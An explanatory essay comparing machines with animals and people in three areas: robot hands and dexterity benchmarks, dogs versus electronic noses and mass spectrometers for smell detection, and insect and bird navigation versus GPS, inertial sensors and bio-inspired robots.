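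This is direct evidence that a small, fixed set of tasks can mislead even when nobody means to cheat. But evaluators who choose their own tasks may still avoid ones that every robot would fail. The robots also had two-fingered grippers, so the test couldn't cover everything a hand does. Most earlier tests centred on grippers, according to 机器之心's *清华团队构建HandsOn灵巧操作基准，66项任务全方位评测机器人双手能力* (2026), a Chinese report on Tsinghua University's new 66-task test of robot hands.

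Success rates usually fall as conditions differ more from those in training. *WLA³* (2026) reports that its robot still succeeded 81.9% of the time on six tasks it had trained on, after changes to the position of objects, the lighting and the background. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated test of tabletop tasks, the developers' own policy succeeded 53.9% of the time in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones.

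New tasks are harder still. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve policies for humanoid robots. The policy that did best on new tasks succeeded in 25.2% of those trials, compared with 80.2% on tasks from its training. When both the task and the surroundings were new, the best policy succeeded in 15.5% of trials.

Figure reported better results for Helix 2.5, a policy it tested in 30 unfamiliar homes in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed the whole task in 56% of trials, Market Business News reports. The robots had trained on the same three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes were new. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are company figures without independent peer review.

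Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes an independent test in November 2026 in which general-purpose language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs on each of ten tasks and was then tested on ten new scenes per task.

Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models earned full marks for moving around a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it.

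The models may do better with different control software. In a separate experiment by Robocurve, which Laurente-Ticong also describes, GPT-6.2 Astra had to make physical robot arms stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With improved controls, the same model succeeded in all ten and took four minutes, which is still slow for this task.

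### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

His explanation was that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and people perform them without noticing how. Abstract reasoning is recent and therefore less refined. If this is right, engineers should find it easiest to beat evolution where it has had the least time, and lists of victories that rely heavily on calculating machines are a poor guide to whether engineers can build better hands.

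A skill's age doesn't predict its difficulty very well. Running is far older than skilled toolmaking, yet robots learned to run first. Fung reports that a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds. Language is recent in evolutionary terms, yet computers mastered arithmetic and checkers decades before they could hold a conversation.

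The difference between running and handling objects may have more to do with physics than with evolutionary history. Brian Machado, the head of a robotics company, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most other tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". A runner on a flat track pushes against a predictable surface, but a hand has to deal with a different object each time.

Another explanation for the difficulty of handling objects is a lack of training data. Recognizing speech and labelling images are old perceptual skills, but computers became good at both when engineers had large collections of examples to train them on. Nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel. If this explanation is right, the difficulty may be temporary, whereas the evolutionary explanation gives no particular reason to expect that.

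Selection may also partly explain the paradox. If 100 tasks were sorted by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, and 25 fell into each of the four groups, there would be no relationship between human and machine difficulty. But tasks that are easy for both are unsurprising, as are tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. A writer who collected only the surprising cases would have 50 tasks, all of them easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse.

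Moravec's observation about one-year-olds was still correct, and handling objects remains hard for machines. The selection problem affects the general rule. Supporting that rule would require a list of tasks that nobody had picked for being surprising.

### Brooks's argument and the replies

Brooks's essay is dated 26 September 2025 (Edwards 2025, *Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills is ‘pure fantasy’*). Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba, and now works at a company that builds wheeled warehouse robots. He writes that investors have asked him why they should fund his company when humanoids will soon take over. He therefore has a commercial interest in the question, as do the companies he criticizes.

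In the essay, Brooks argues against training humanoids mainly on videos of people at work. The approach was inspired by successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language models, but he argues that in each case engineers first put the raw signal into a suitable form, often with technology that earlier generations had developed for people. Speech systems, for example, build on decades of work on telephone networks that established which parts of a sound a listener needs.

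People have no established way to record touch, send it over a distance and play it back. Since human dexterity depends on touch, Brooks concludes that video leaves out essential data. He also doubts that a robot should learn to go directly from its current sensations to its next action, because people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

Brooks expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace people in manual jobs within decades at lower cost and equal quality.

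The companies make the opposite bet. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reported that a humanoid had learned to move around from human video alone, with no robot data. But moving around requires much less contact with objects than the skills Brooks was discussing.

Helix 2.5 is stronger evidence for Figure's side. In the company's comparison, the robots completed 56% of household trials after learning from its recordings of human behaviour and 9% without them. If those figures are right, the recordings seem to help a great deal. But Benjie Holson, a roboticist whose criticisms Brooks quotes, had already singled out towels and T-shirts as things a robot can handle without a sense of touch, because it can see its grip and an error of one to three centimetres does little harm. Success at folding towels is therefore weak evidence that a robot could thread a needle.

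Holson also published a harder test, the "Humanoid Olympics", which lists 15 tasks that an eight-year-old can do, such as peeling an orange. Brooks cited the list in his essay as evidence of what robots lacked. Understanding AI reports that the start-up Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of the tasks three and a half months after Holson published the list. Its robot succeeded 52% of the time and mostly took four to ten times as long as a person.

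That was faster progress than Brooks's tone suggests, although the robot learned each task separately. Turning a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, far more practice than a child would need. The robot also turned a key in a lock without any force sensing, which counts against a strict claim that precise work requires touch. But Rivière and Denain found no demonstration that it could open other locks.

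Builders are also adding touch sensors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* claims that fingertip sensors and palm cameras let the robot pick out single pills, which it couldn't do before. If so, this supports Brooks's view that touch matters but weakens his case against the companies, because he was mainly criticizing the use of video alone. When a reader suggested using other kinds of sensor instead of touch, Brooks replied that he wasn't arguing against those.

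Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that she lives remarkably independently, but her dexterity is very different from what manual jobs in factories or nursing require.

A third reader made a better objection, that enough video might make up for the lack of touch. Sceptics once said that computers couldn't master language from text alone, because words refer to things outside the text, and language models proved them wrong. But the same reader noted that the internet supplied an enormous amount of text, and nothing similar exists for handling objects.

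People who build generalist robots agree with much of Brooks's assessment of current robots. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that picking up a Coke can is very difficult. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, called manipulation the core unsolved problem in robotics. They disagree with Brooks mainly about how soon learning from more data will solve it, and one year of results is not enough to settle a ten-year forecast.

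### One task or the whole range

Engineers win when the comparison covers one fixed task, and hands win when it covers the whole range of things people do with them. Rivière and Denain's review allows a rough count. They graded eleven industrial and household tasks that involve handling objects, using the best available robot for each:

| Grade | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | 1 | Picking and placing varied items |
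| Works in the laboratory | 3 | Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | 5 | Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants |
| Early research | 2 | Cooking, assembling furniture |

Most adults can do nearly all eleven tasks with the same pair of hands. The count may even overstate what robots can do, because the reviewers chose tasks partly for having enough demonstrations to assess, which excludes tasks nobody has tried with a robot. It also uses the best robot for each task, although no single robot can do them all.

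The gap is wider for long jobs. A robot that completes each step of a ten-step job 95% of the time gets through the whole job without a mistake only about 60% of the time, assuming errors are independent. At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%. Fung writes that several robots can fold a towel, but none can yet reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing.

However, household tasks also favour hands, because people designed door handles, shirt buttons, scissors and jars for human fingers. Machines would compare better on a list that included unloading heavy boxes all day or welding the same joint thousands of times.

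Engineers often avoid the problem by changing the objects. Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and suction cups developed together, so that a robot can now grab a parcel more easily with suction than any other way. This works well for a warehouse owner, and a machine with fingers might work worse. Similarly, a dishwasher doesn't scrub plates the way hands do. But somebody still has to load it, and in the November test the best language models were mostly unable to do so.

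## Smell: dogs, insects and electronic noses

The usual lists of engineers' victories over evolution leave out smell, as they do handling objects. Admirers of nature cite smell more often, because police forces and armies still use dogs to find explosives, drugs and human remains. Their examples need the same scrutiny as the aeroplane and the wheel, because a writer can also cherry-pick which dogs to compare with which instruments.

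### How a nose works

Smelling begins when airborne molecules bind to receptor proteins on nerve cells in the nose. Each cell carries mostly one type of receptor. A receptor type responds to many different molecules, and most molecules activate several types, so the brain recognises a smell from the pattern of activity across all the receptor types.

People have about 400 working genes for smell receptors and dogs have about 800 (Becher, Schneider and colleagues, 2026, *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*). If every smell activated exactly five of 400 receptor types, there would be about 83 billion possible patterns. This doesn't measure how many smells people can tell apart, but it shows how a few hundred receptor types can represent a huge variety of molecules, including ones our ancestors never encountered.

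Dogs have many more receptor cells than people do, and they breathe out through slits at the sides of the nostrils, which keeps fresh air flowing over the cells. Becher and colleagues report that people struggle to identify more than four substances in a mixture, while mice can pick out a target among 14 others.

To find the source of a smell, an animal has to follow its plume, the trail of scent that the wind carries away. Turbulence breaks a plume into wisps with clean air between them, so the smell doesn't get steadily stronger towards the source. A male moth following a female's scent flies upwind when it meets a wisp and zigzags across the wind when it loses the trail. This works even if the moth can't measure the concentration precisely.

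### How machines detect smells

An electronic nose copies the animal arrangement, with sensors that each respond to many gases and a program, trained on examples, that matches the pattern of responses to a known smell. Many use metal oxide sensors, which are heated films whose electrical resistance changes when gases react at the surface. Most electronic noses have no more than a few dozen types of sensor, far fewer than the receptor types in a human nose. *Detection of Solid-Phase Explosives Using an Electroantennogram-Based Biohybrid Sensor with Active Sniffing* (Rubinstein, Shvil and colleagues, 2026) notes that metal oxide sensors are sensitive but use a lot of power and distinguish smells less well when conditions such as humidity change.

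A mass spectrometer works quite differently. It gives molecules an electric charge, which turns them into ions, and then sorts the ions by mass. In one common design, a voltage V accelerates ions of charge q and mass m down a tube of length L, and the instrument times their arrival:

t = L √(m / 2qV)

An ion four times as heavy takes twice as long. Many molecules also break into fragments, whose masses help identify the original. For a mixture, chemists often first pass the sample through a gas chromatograph, a long thin tube in which different substances travel at different speeds.

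Airports commonly use a simpler relative, the ion mobility spectrometer, which measures how fast ions drift through a gas. Its operators seldom sample the air. *Acoustic Signatures in Laser-Induced Plasmas for Detection of Explosives in Traces* explains that most solid explosives give off so little vapour that people mostly collect particles by wiping surfaces.

Engineers have changed some explosives to make them easier to detect, much as soft packaging makes parcels easier for robots to grip. Air saturated with vapour from RDX, a common military explosive, contains only about 30 molecules of it per trillion, and RDX inside a plastic explosive gives off even less. According to *Rapid Detection and Quantification of DMNB Vapors*, an instrument can instead detect a marker, a chemical in the explosive that evaporates much more easily. This works only if the manufacturer adds the marker. *Congress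 told IEDs will remain 'weapon of choice' for decades* (Bosker, 2012) reports a US military estimate that nearly 87% of the improvised bombs used against coalition forces in Afghanistan contained homemade explosives.

### Detection limits

A detection limit is the smallest amount of a substance that an animal or instrument can reliably detect. Researchers usually give limits for vapours as a share of the air, in parts per million, billion, trillion or quadrillion, each a thousand times smaller than the last.

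The claim that dogs are more sensitive than instruments compares a very good result for dogs with ordinary results for instruments. *Canine Detection of the Volatilome*, a review of dogs as disease detectors, puts the limit for dogs at one part per trillion, three orders of magnitude below what instruments can reliably detect. *Expert considerations and consensus for using dogs to detect human SARS-CoV-2-infections* repeats the claim. But by 2012 a laboratory mass spectrometer had detected vapour from the explosive RDX in real time at less than 25 parts per quadrillion, under a fortieth of the figure for dogs, by giving the RDX molecules more time to collide with ions in the air.

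Estimates of dogs' sensitivity to smells also vary enormously. *Odor impact of volatiles emitted from marijuana, cocaine, heroin* describes two early studies that tested dogs on the same acids. In one, the dogs chose between three odour ports and got sugar for the right answer. In the other, they sat down when a dish on the floor smelled of the acid. For butyric acid, which gives rancid butter its smell, dogs were almost three billion times more sensitive than people in the first study and about 900 times less sensitive in the second, a difference of twelve orders of magnitude.

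The table also includes figures for insects from Rubinstein and colleagues and for dogs from *Canine “Sniffin’ Sticks” enable behavioural olfactometry to complement neurological examination in dogs*.

| Substance | Detector | Lowest level reported |
|---|---|---|
| Butyric acid | Dogs, first study | 0.0000015 parts per trillion |
| Butyric acid | Dogs, second study | 3.7 parts per million |
| Butyric acid | People | 3.9 parts per billion |
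| Amyl acetate (smells of banana) | Dogs, various studies | From parts per million to about 1 part per trillion |
| Eugenol (smells of cloves) | Dogs | Below 84 parts per quadrillion |
| TNT | Trained honeybees | Parts per trillion |
| TNT | Locust antenna | 2.67 picograms |
| RDX | Laboratory mass spectrometer | Below 25 parts per quadrillion |

No substance in the table has figures for all three of dogs, insects and instruments. The locust figure is a mass of TNT, about seven billion molecules, so it can't be ranked against concentrations in air.

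Individual dogs differ too. In *Canine Olfactory Thresholds to Amyl Acetate in a Biomedical Detection Scenario*, ten dogs tried to smell amyl acetate diluted in mineral oil. Three detected it at one part in a billion or weaker, but none of the other seven detected it below one part in 100 million. The paper equates its lowest estimate, one part in 1.5 billion, with 1.5 parts per trillion, but the correct figure is about 0.7 parts per billion, roughly 450 times higher. Citing only the best dog, with the wrong unit, could make a typical dog look thousands of times more sensitive than it was.

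The consensus paper on SARS-CoV-2 also mentions an unpublished study in which dogs detected concentrations of around 10⁻²¹. If that figure is a liquid dilution, a millilitre would contain only about four molecules of a typical scent, and few of them would reach the air. The experimenters would have to rule out contaminated containers and unintended cues before attributing such a result to smell.

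### A sensor and a search system

A better sensor does not by itself make a better search system, because searching also depends on movement. In a steady wind, the average concentration of a smell falls very roughly with the square of the distance from its source, so a dog that walks from 30 metres away to one metre away raises the concentration at its nose about 900 times. Moving in the right direction therefore gains the dog nearly as much as the thousandfold advantage that dogs supposedly have over instruments.

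Instruments do better than dogs at analysing a sample that has already been collected. *Sorbent Film-Coated Passive Samplers for Explosives Vapour Detection Part B* notes that a mass spectrometer can identify an explosive and measure how much there is, and that dogs can do neither. It adds that handheld detectors are slow and laborious over large areas and that false positives have been a problem. *Use of mass spectrometric vapor analysis to improve canine explosive detection efficiency* (2017) describes a mass spectrometer that analyses vapour in about a second. The researchers built it to find out what dogs in training were actually smelling, and they still called dogs the gold standard for detecting explosives in many situations.

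Dogs do better when the source is faint, its position is unknown and other smells surround it. Becher and colleagues tested the effect of surrounding smells in more than 1,150 runs with eight dogs. In each run a dog checked six boxes, one of which held cans giving off a trace of TNT. The team filled all six boxes with vapour from petroleum or from n-decane, a simpler hydrocarbon, at low or high concentrations. Neither vapour made the dogs significantly worse at finding the TNT at either concentration. The dogs had needed about three weeks of training to recognise the cans reliably.

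Direct comparisons in the field are rare. *A case study comparing the detection ability of cadaver detection dogs* tested New South Wales police dogs and an electronic nose with metal oxide sensors on the same buried remains. Both responded to the groups of chemicals under study. The dogs' correct alerts tended to coincide with stronger readings from the electronic nose, but the samples were small and the correlations were not statistically significant. The study helps explain what cadaver dogs respond to, but it doesn't show whether dogs or the electronic nose are better at finding graves.

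### Dogs and detectors in Iraq and Afghanistan

Improvised bombs killed more US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan than any other weapon. In 2006 the US Defense Department created the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) to deal with them. Nearly $9.5 billion had gone into detection since the 2006 fiscal year, according to *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight* (Pellerin, 2010), an official report of a briefing by JIEDDO's director, Lieutenant General Michael Oates. Troops had been finding about 50% of the bombs since 2004. Oates said that foot patrols with a local partner and a bomb-sniffing dog had the best detection rate, "sometimes as high as 80 percent".

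Popular Science's *After $19 Billion Spent Over Six Years, Pentagon Realizes the Best Bomb* (2010) presented bomb detection as a contest in which the most sophisticated detectors found 50% of bombs and dogs raised the figure to 80%. A speech to Congress, transcribed by Vote Smart, made the same comparison to argue for more dogs in airport and transport security.

This misreads both numbers. The 50% was the share that troops found by any means, including by eye and with dogs. The 80% was a best case for one kind of patrol, which differed from others in other ways besides having a dog.

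*Detecting Improvised Explosive Devices* (Benson, 2012), a US Army officer's student paper at the Army War College, repeats the 80% figure for dogs. But it also reports declassified data in which troops on foot found 79% of bombs before they exploded, compared with 41% for troops in vehicles. Soldiers on foot see more and talk to local people, so walking may account for much of the success that others credited to dogs. Of the bombs soldiers found, Benson attributes 80% to their own senses and 20% to technology. Technology therefore found only about a tenth of all the bombs, which is a poor return on the spending, but that share doesn't measure how well a detector worked where soldiers used it.

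Less than two years after Oates's briefing, JIEDDO reversed its ranking. A spokesman told The Washington Times (2012) that it was putting less emphasis on dogs because handheld sensors and other technologies were "far more effective". He said that dogs did well when soldiers treated them like machines, but that soldiers made friends with them. He also said that the military had no good procedure for teaching people to use dogs, though he still considered them effective at finding homemade explosives.

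Neither official described a controlled trial. A fair trial would compare foot patrols using dogs, handheld sensors or neither on similar routes, and would run them in the same months because the bombs kept changing. Benson quotes a warning that bomb-makers could alter their methods within weeks, or even hours, so a detector's results could worsen even if the detector stayed the same. By September 2012, Bosker reports, the military was finding more bombs before they exploded, and JIEDDO's new director credited training, equipment and tactics together.

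The comparison also involves risk. Oates pointed out that the patrol with the best detection rate also worked closest to the bombs. A sensor that found fewer bombs but worked from a safe distance could still save more lives.

### Weaknesses in the evidence on dogs

Many studies of dogs are small. *Canine "Sniffin' Sticks"* reports that earlier studies of amyl acetate used two to ten dogs. *Exploring canine's olfactive threshold in artificial urine for medical detection* describes a double-blind test of two dogs, a Labrador and a springer spaniel, whose detection limits differed about thirtyfold.

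The handler can also affect the result. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* warns that a handler who knows or suspects where the target is may unintentionally prompt the dog to alert. Becher and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the position from the handlers, who turned their backs until a light showed whether the dog was right. A dog's performance can also depend on its relationship with its handler, which isn't normally true of a sensor and its operator. In the nine-dog study *You Are Not My Handler!*, the dogs detected fewer targets with a second handler than with their first, and three of them found nothing for the second.

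Even a careful trial can overstate how well a dog would perform at work. Becher and colleagues admitted dogs to the main tests only after the dogs had found the plain TNT at least 90% of the time, so the results describe dogs that had passed this screening. Every run also contained exactly one target, whereas most real searches contain none.

False alerts matter much more when real targets are rare. *Synthetic Cadaver Odorants and the Sulfur Gap* cites a study in which cadaver dogs detected 75–100% of targets and correctly ignored 91–100% of other samples. If a dog or machine that correctly ignores 91% searched 1,000 places, one of which holds remains, it would give about 90 false alerts.

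Some apparent false alerts, however, are correct. Whenever the dogs in Becher and colleagues' test kept alerting at the same wrong box, chemical analysis confirmed that traces of TNT had contaminated it. Researchers using the one-second mass spectrometer also found explosive vapour in samples that were supposed to be blank. Poor testing can therefore make dogs look either worse or better than they are.

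The US airport security agency began using dogs to screen passengers in April 2011, before it had established that they were effective, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### An odour map, insect antennae and drones

For a long time nobody could reliably predict a smell from a molecule's structure. Carvone, for example, has two mirror-image forms, one of which smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. In 2023 Brian Lee, Emily Mayhew and colleagues published a machine-learned map of odours in *Science*. They trained a neural network on about 5,000 molecules that people had described with words such as "fruity". The network treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds and places it near others that it predicts will smell similar.

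The team then tested the map on 400 molecules the network had never seen. For slightly more than half of them, the network's description was closer to the average of a trained human panel than the median panelist's was. This is a real success at a task people do by smelling, but the network starts from a known chemical formula and handles only one molecule at a time. It doesn't detect molecules in the air, and it predicts how people would describe a smell rather than what a dog would notice.

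*COLIP-2* (2026) tries to connect this kind of map to a sensor. Its developers trained a model to place molecules, electronic-nose readings, words and images in a shared space, so that a reading from the air can highlight the likely source in a photograph. They report that the matches are strongest for broad families of odours and that the model confuses similar smells. They add that tracking a particular molecule is harder for a robot because the molecule may react with others in the air before reaching the robot.

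Another approach uses an animal's own sensor. Rubinstein and colleagues removed an antenna from a desert locust, placed it between two electrodes and drew air over it in controlled sniffs. An antenna has more than 50,000 smell-sensitive nerve cells, and the shape of its electrical signal over time depends on the odour. A program learned to recognise these shapes.

The antenna responded to air from a vial with one milligram of solid TNT, the smallest amount tested. The team estimated that 2.67 picograms reached the antenna. Laboratory instruments were slightly more sensitive, but they usually need someone to prepare the sample. The system chose correctly among TNT, RDX, turmeric, thymol (the main scent of thyme) and plain air 72% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the only choices were TNT and RDX, it was right 54% of the time, not significantly better than chance.

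The researchers ran each experiment within 30 minutes of removing the antenna, because a detached antenna gradually stops responding. The amplifier and computer were also stationary, so somebody would have to carry the sensor to the explosive. The team proposes a portable version, or a swarm of them.

*Chasing Ghosts* (2026) addresses one part of the problem, moving towards the source of a smell. It describes drones that located a chemical source using several methods borrowed from animals, and concludes that smell alone is enough for the task, although a camera can help. A bomb dog has a harder job, because the source may be underground, give off almost no vapour and be surrounded by fuel, food and rubbish.

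## Navigation: migrating animals, desert ants and satellite positioning

A smartphone can find its position to within a few metres almost anywhere outdoors, and nobody has found an animal that can do the same. But the phone depends on about thirty satellites, so anyone comparing it with an ant or a bird has to decide whether to count the satellites as part of the phone.

### How a desert ant gets home

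The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* is about a centimetre long and searches for dead insects on the salt pans of Tunisia. Many ants follow scent trails back to the nest, but the heat there destroys scent trails too quickly. *C. fortis* relies mainly on path integration, which means adding up its own movements to keep a running estimate of the direction and distance home. If an ant walks distances d₁, d₂ and so on in compass directions ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, the way home is

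(north, east) = −(Σ dᵢ cos ψᵢ, Σ dᵢ sin ψᵢ)

An ant that walks 30 m north and then 40 m east is 50 m from its nest, and it can walk straight back instead of retracing its 70 m path.

The ant needs a compass for this, and it mainly uses the sun's position and the polarisation of skylight. Air scatters sunlight so that the light waves vibrate mostly in one direction, and this direction varies across the sky in a pattern centred on the sun. The ant's eyes can detect the pattern, so a patch of clear sky is enough even when the sun is hidden. The sun moves about 15° an hour on average, so the ant also has to allow for the time of day. According to *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, it can also take its direction from the wind and the Earth's magnetic field.

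The ant measures distance partly with a kind of step counter. Researchers glued stilts to the legs of ants that had just reached food, and the ants walked too far on the way home. Ants with shortened legs stopped too soon. Researchers disagree about a second cue, the speed at which the ground seems to slide past the ant's eyes. According to *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector*, earlier experiments ruled it out as a main source of information. *Two distance memories in desert ants* treats it as a separate way of measuring distance and leaves open how it interacts with the step counter.

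One ant that researchers tracked wandered 592.1 m in about 20 minutes, then went 140.5 m straight back to its nest in six minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robot Attempts to Navigate As Well As a Tiny Desert Ant*. *The role of learning-walk related multisensory experience in rewiring visual circuits* reports that ants may walk as far as 1,500 m in one outing and go 350 m or more from the nest.

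The famous track shows a single trip that makes a good illustration, and ants are often less exact. Errors add up along the way, and *Re-Visiting of Plentiful Food Sources and Food Search Strategies in Desert Ants* puts the limit on the accuracy of steering without landmarks at a few degrees. An error of 3° over 140 m would put an ant about 7 m to one side of its nest entrance, which is often just a small hole in the ground.

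Ants make up the difference by learning what the nest's surroundings look like, searching in loops if they miss the nest, and following the plume of carbon dioxide from its entrance. On flat salt pans with few landmarks, they also build taller nest hills, according to *How the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis uses its nest hill for homing*.

### Across the Pacific

A young bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that breeds in Alaska, made the longest recorded non-stop flight by any bird. It left Alaska on 13 October 2022 and landed in Tasmania 11 days and one hour later, after flying about 13,560 km at an average of about 51 km/h, according to Guinness World Records' *Longest non-stop migration by a bird*. BirdLife Australia (2022) notes that the flight was around 2,000 km longer than the famous flight of an earlier godwit, E7.

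The US Geological Survey's *Juvenile bar-tailed godwit "B6" Sets World Record* gives the bird's age as four months, so the record flight was its first migration. The researchers were tracking young godwits partly to learn how they find their way, which nobody fully understands.

Migrating birds have a sun compass and a magnetic one, but researchers still disagree about how they sense the magnetic field. One hypothesis is that light sets off a chemical reaction in a protein in the eye, and the direction of the field affects the result. Another is that tiny crystals of magnetite, an iron mineral, pull on nerve endings. The best-known evidence for the magnetite hypothesis was iron-rich cells in pigeons' beaks, but in 2012 these turned out to be immune cells.

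A compass alone also doesn't let a bird correct for being blown off course, because the bird needs some sense of its position. Researchers haven't settled whether that sense comes from variations in the magnetic field, smells or something else.

The godwit's flight is better evidence of endurance than of accurate navigation, because nobody knows where the bird was trying to go. The record is also subject to survivorship bias. If another tagged bird had got lost and come down in the ocean, its transmitter would have stopped, and its flight would not appear in any list of records.

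### Satellites and inertial sensors

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the time that radio signals take to arrive. Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time of sending. If satellite i is at position sᵢ and sends its signal at time tᵢ, and the receiver's clock reads Tᵢ when the signal arrives, then

|r − sᵢ| = c(Tᵢ − b − tᵢ)

where r is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's clock. The unknowns are the three coordinates of r and the clock error b, so the receiver needs four satellites. Timing has to be extremely precise, because an error of a millionth of a second corresponds to 300 m. Ground stations track the satellites and send them corrections.

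Smartphones are typically accurate to within 4.9 m under open sky, according to the US government's page *GPS Accuracy*. Accuracy is worse near buildings and trees. Better equipment can reduce the error to a few centimetres. The receiver weighs a few grams with its antenna and typically uses less than a tenth of a watt.

A phone's positioning error also doesn't grow with the length of the journey. In one study, honeybees flying for the first time to a feeding site 2,300 m from the hive mostly began searching about 200 m away. A phone would have been about 40 times closer, and it would still be accurate to within 4.9 m after crossing the Pacific. If we ignore the cost of the satellites, engineers win by a wide margin, but an error of 4.9 m would still leave an ant nearly 500 body lengths from its nest entrance.

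Inertial navigation is the engineers' main alternative that needs no outside signals. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure turns, and a computer adds them up, much as in path integration. The weakness is that a small constant error in measured acceleration, a, produces a position error of

½at²

after time t. With an error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the position is off by 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten.

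Much better sensors exist, but they are heavier. The inertial unit in an airliner typically drifts by one or two kilometres an hour, uses tens of watts and weighs several kilograms, while the godwit weighs about half a kilogram. At that rate of drift, the unit's position estimate would be off by hundreds of kilometres after the godwit's 265-hour flight.

### Robots that find their own way home

A fairer comparison for the ant is a machine that navigates using only what it carries and what it can sense around it, such as the sun or a tree. *AntBot* (Dupeyroux, Serres and Viollet, 2019) describes a six-legged robot with only 14 pixels. Two of them, under rotating polarising filters, served as a sky compass, and the other 12 measured how fast the ground moved past. The robot also counted its strides.

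AntBot weighs 2.3 kg, and its Raspberry Pi 2B computer alone uses a few watts. It wandered for about 14 m in total and returned to its starting point with a mean homing error of 0.67% of the distance covered.

Published figures for AntBot's navigation error differ. *The first walking robot that moves without GPS*, a press release from CNRS, the French research organisation that helped build the robot, gives a precision of up to 1 cm. Dupeyroux's doctoral thesis, *Navigation autonome bio-inspirée appliquée à un robot hexapode* (2019), gives an average error of about 6 cm on paths of 5 to 15 m. Both can be true, since the first is a best result and the second an average, but a reader of the press release would think the robot about six times more accurate than it usually was.

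The robot's trips were also very short. The tracked ant covered 732.6 m, about 52 times as far as AntBot. The researchers preferred to measure distance in body lengths, and by that measure the 45-centimetre robot would have to walk more than 32 km to match the ant. Body length is a demanding metric for a large robot, but the ant also travelled much farther in metres, at around a hundred-thousandth of the robot's weight.

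*Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes a small drone that copies the flights bees make before they start foraging. The drone first flies a short looping pattern around its home, taking panoramic pictures. It uses path integration to label each picture with the direction and distance home, and a small neural network learns to predict the label from the picture. The drone can then fly far away and head back by path integration. Once it is near enough to recognise the surroundings, the network corrects the error that has built up.

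The correction matters because the drone has no compass, and its heading estimate drifts by about 5° in 100 seconds. Over a straight return of 150 m, a 5° error would put it 13 m to one side.

The drone got within 0.5 m of home on every flight of 30 to 110 m and on 70% of flights of 200 to 600 m, but there were few flights. In the large outdoor area, it succeeded on four of five flights on calmer days and two of four in strong wind, which tilted the camera. All 17 flights elsewhere succeeded, but a drone with a true success rate of 84% would have about a one in twenty chance of 17 successes in a row.

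The networks take up 3.4 and 42 kilobytes. A conventional mapping program used about 600 megabytes for one of the same test sites. Its map would let a robot travel between any two points, though, while the bee-inspired network only guides it home.

The drone's computer, a Raspberry Pi 4, weighs 46 g without its battery and uses several watts. An entire honeybee weighs about a tenth of a gram and uses roughly a twentieth of a watt in flight.

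Even this drone had some outside help. The researchers usually trained its network on a laptop on the ground, although the method also worked when the drone did its own training. At the large outdoor site they put objects on the ground as landmarks, which is also why ants build nest hills. A 2025 robot that Ou and colleagues describe is harder to classify. It found its way home by sight from up to 18 m away with a 9-kilobyte network, but it had used satellite positions to learn which way home was.

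### Insects don't win on every measure

Leaving aside size and range, machines do surprisingly well on the accuracy of path integration alone. Ou and colleagues simulated 1,000 trips in which a drone searched for three minutes and then flew straight home without using landmarks. They repeated this with errors fitted to different animals and machines. For each, they compared the circle around home that held 99% of the arrival points with the circle that held 99% of the points where the outward flights ended.

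| Errors fitted to | Arrival circle as a share of flight area | As a share of flight radius |
|---|---|---|
| Desert ants | 7.6% | 28% |
| The team's own drone, no compass | 3.84% | 20% |
| Honeybees | 3.4% | 18% |
| A drone method that needs much more computing | 0.74% | 9% |
| A drone with a magnetic compass | 0.24% | 5% |

The last column is the square root of the one before it. It means, for example, that if the team's drone flew out to about 100 m, nearly all its returns would end within 20 m of home.

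The figures for insects are rough. The ant data come from ants that researchers caught 10 m from the nest and released elsewhere. The bees had learned where the food was from other bees' dances, so their errors include any mistakes in the message. Ou and colleagues call the model a coarse approximation. Even so, this evidence contradicts the claim that no machine can match an insect's sense of direction. The insects' advantage is that they navigate for their whole working lives with a tiny brain and almost no power.

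### What dependence on satellites costs

GPS signals are very weak at the ground because the satellites are about 20,000 km up. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so the signal from a one-watt jammer a kilometre away is roughly 800,000 times as strong at the receiver as the satellite's.

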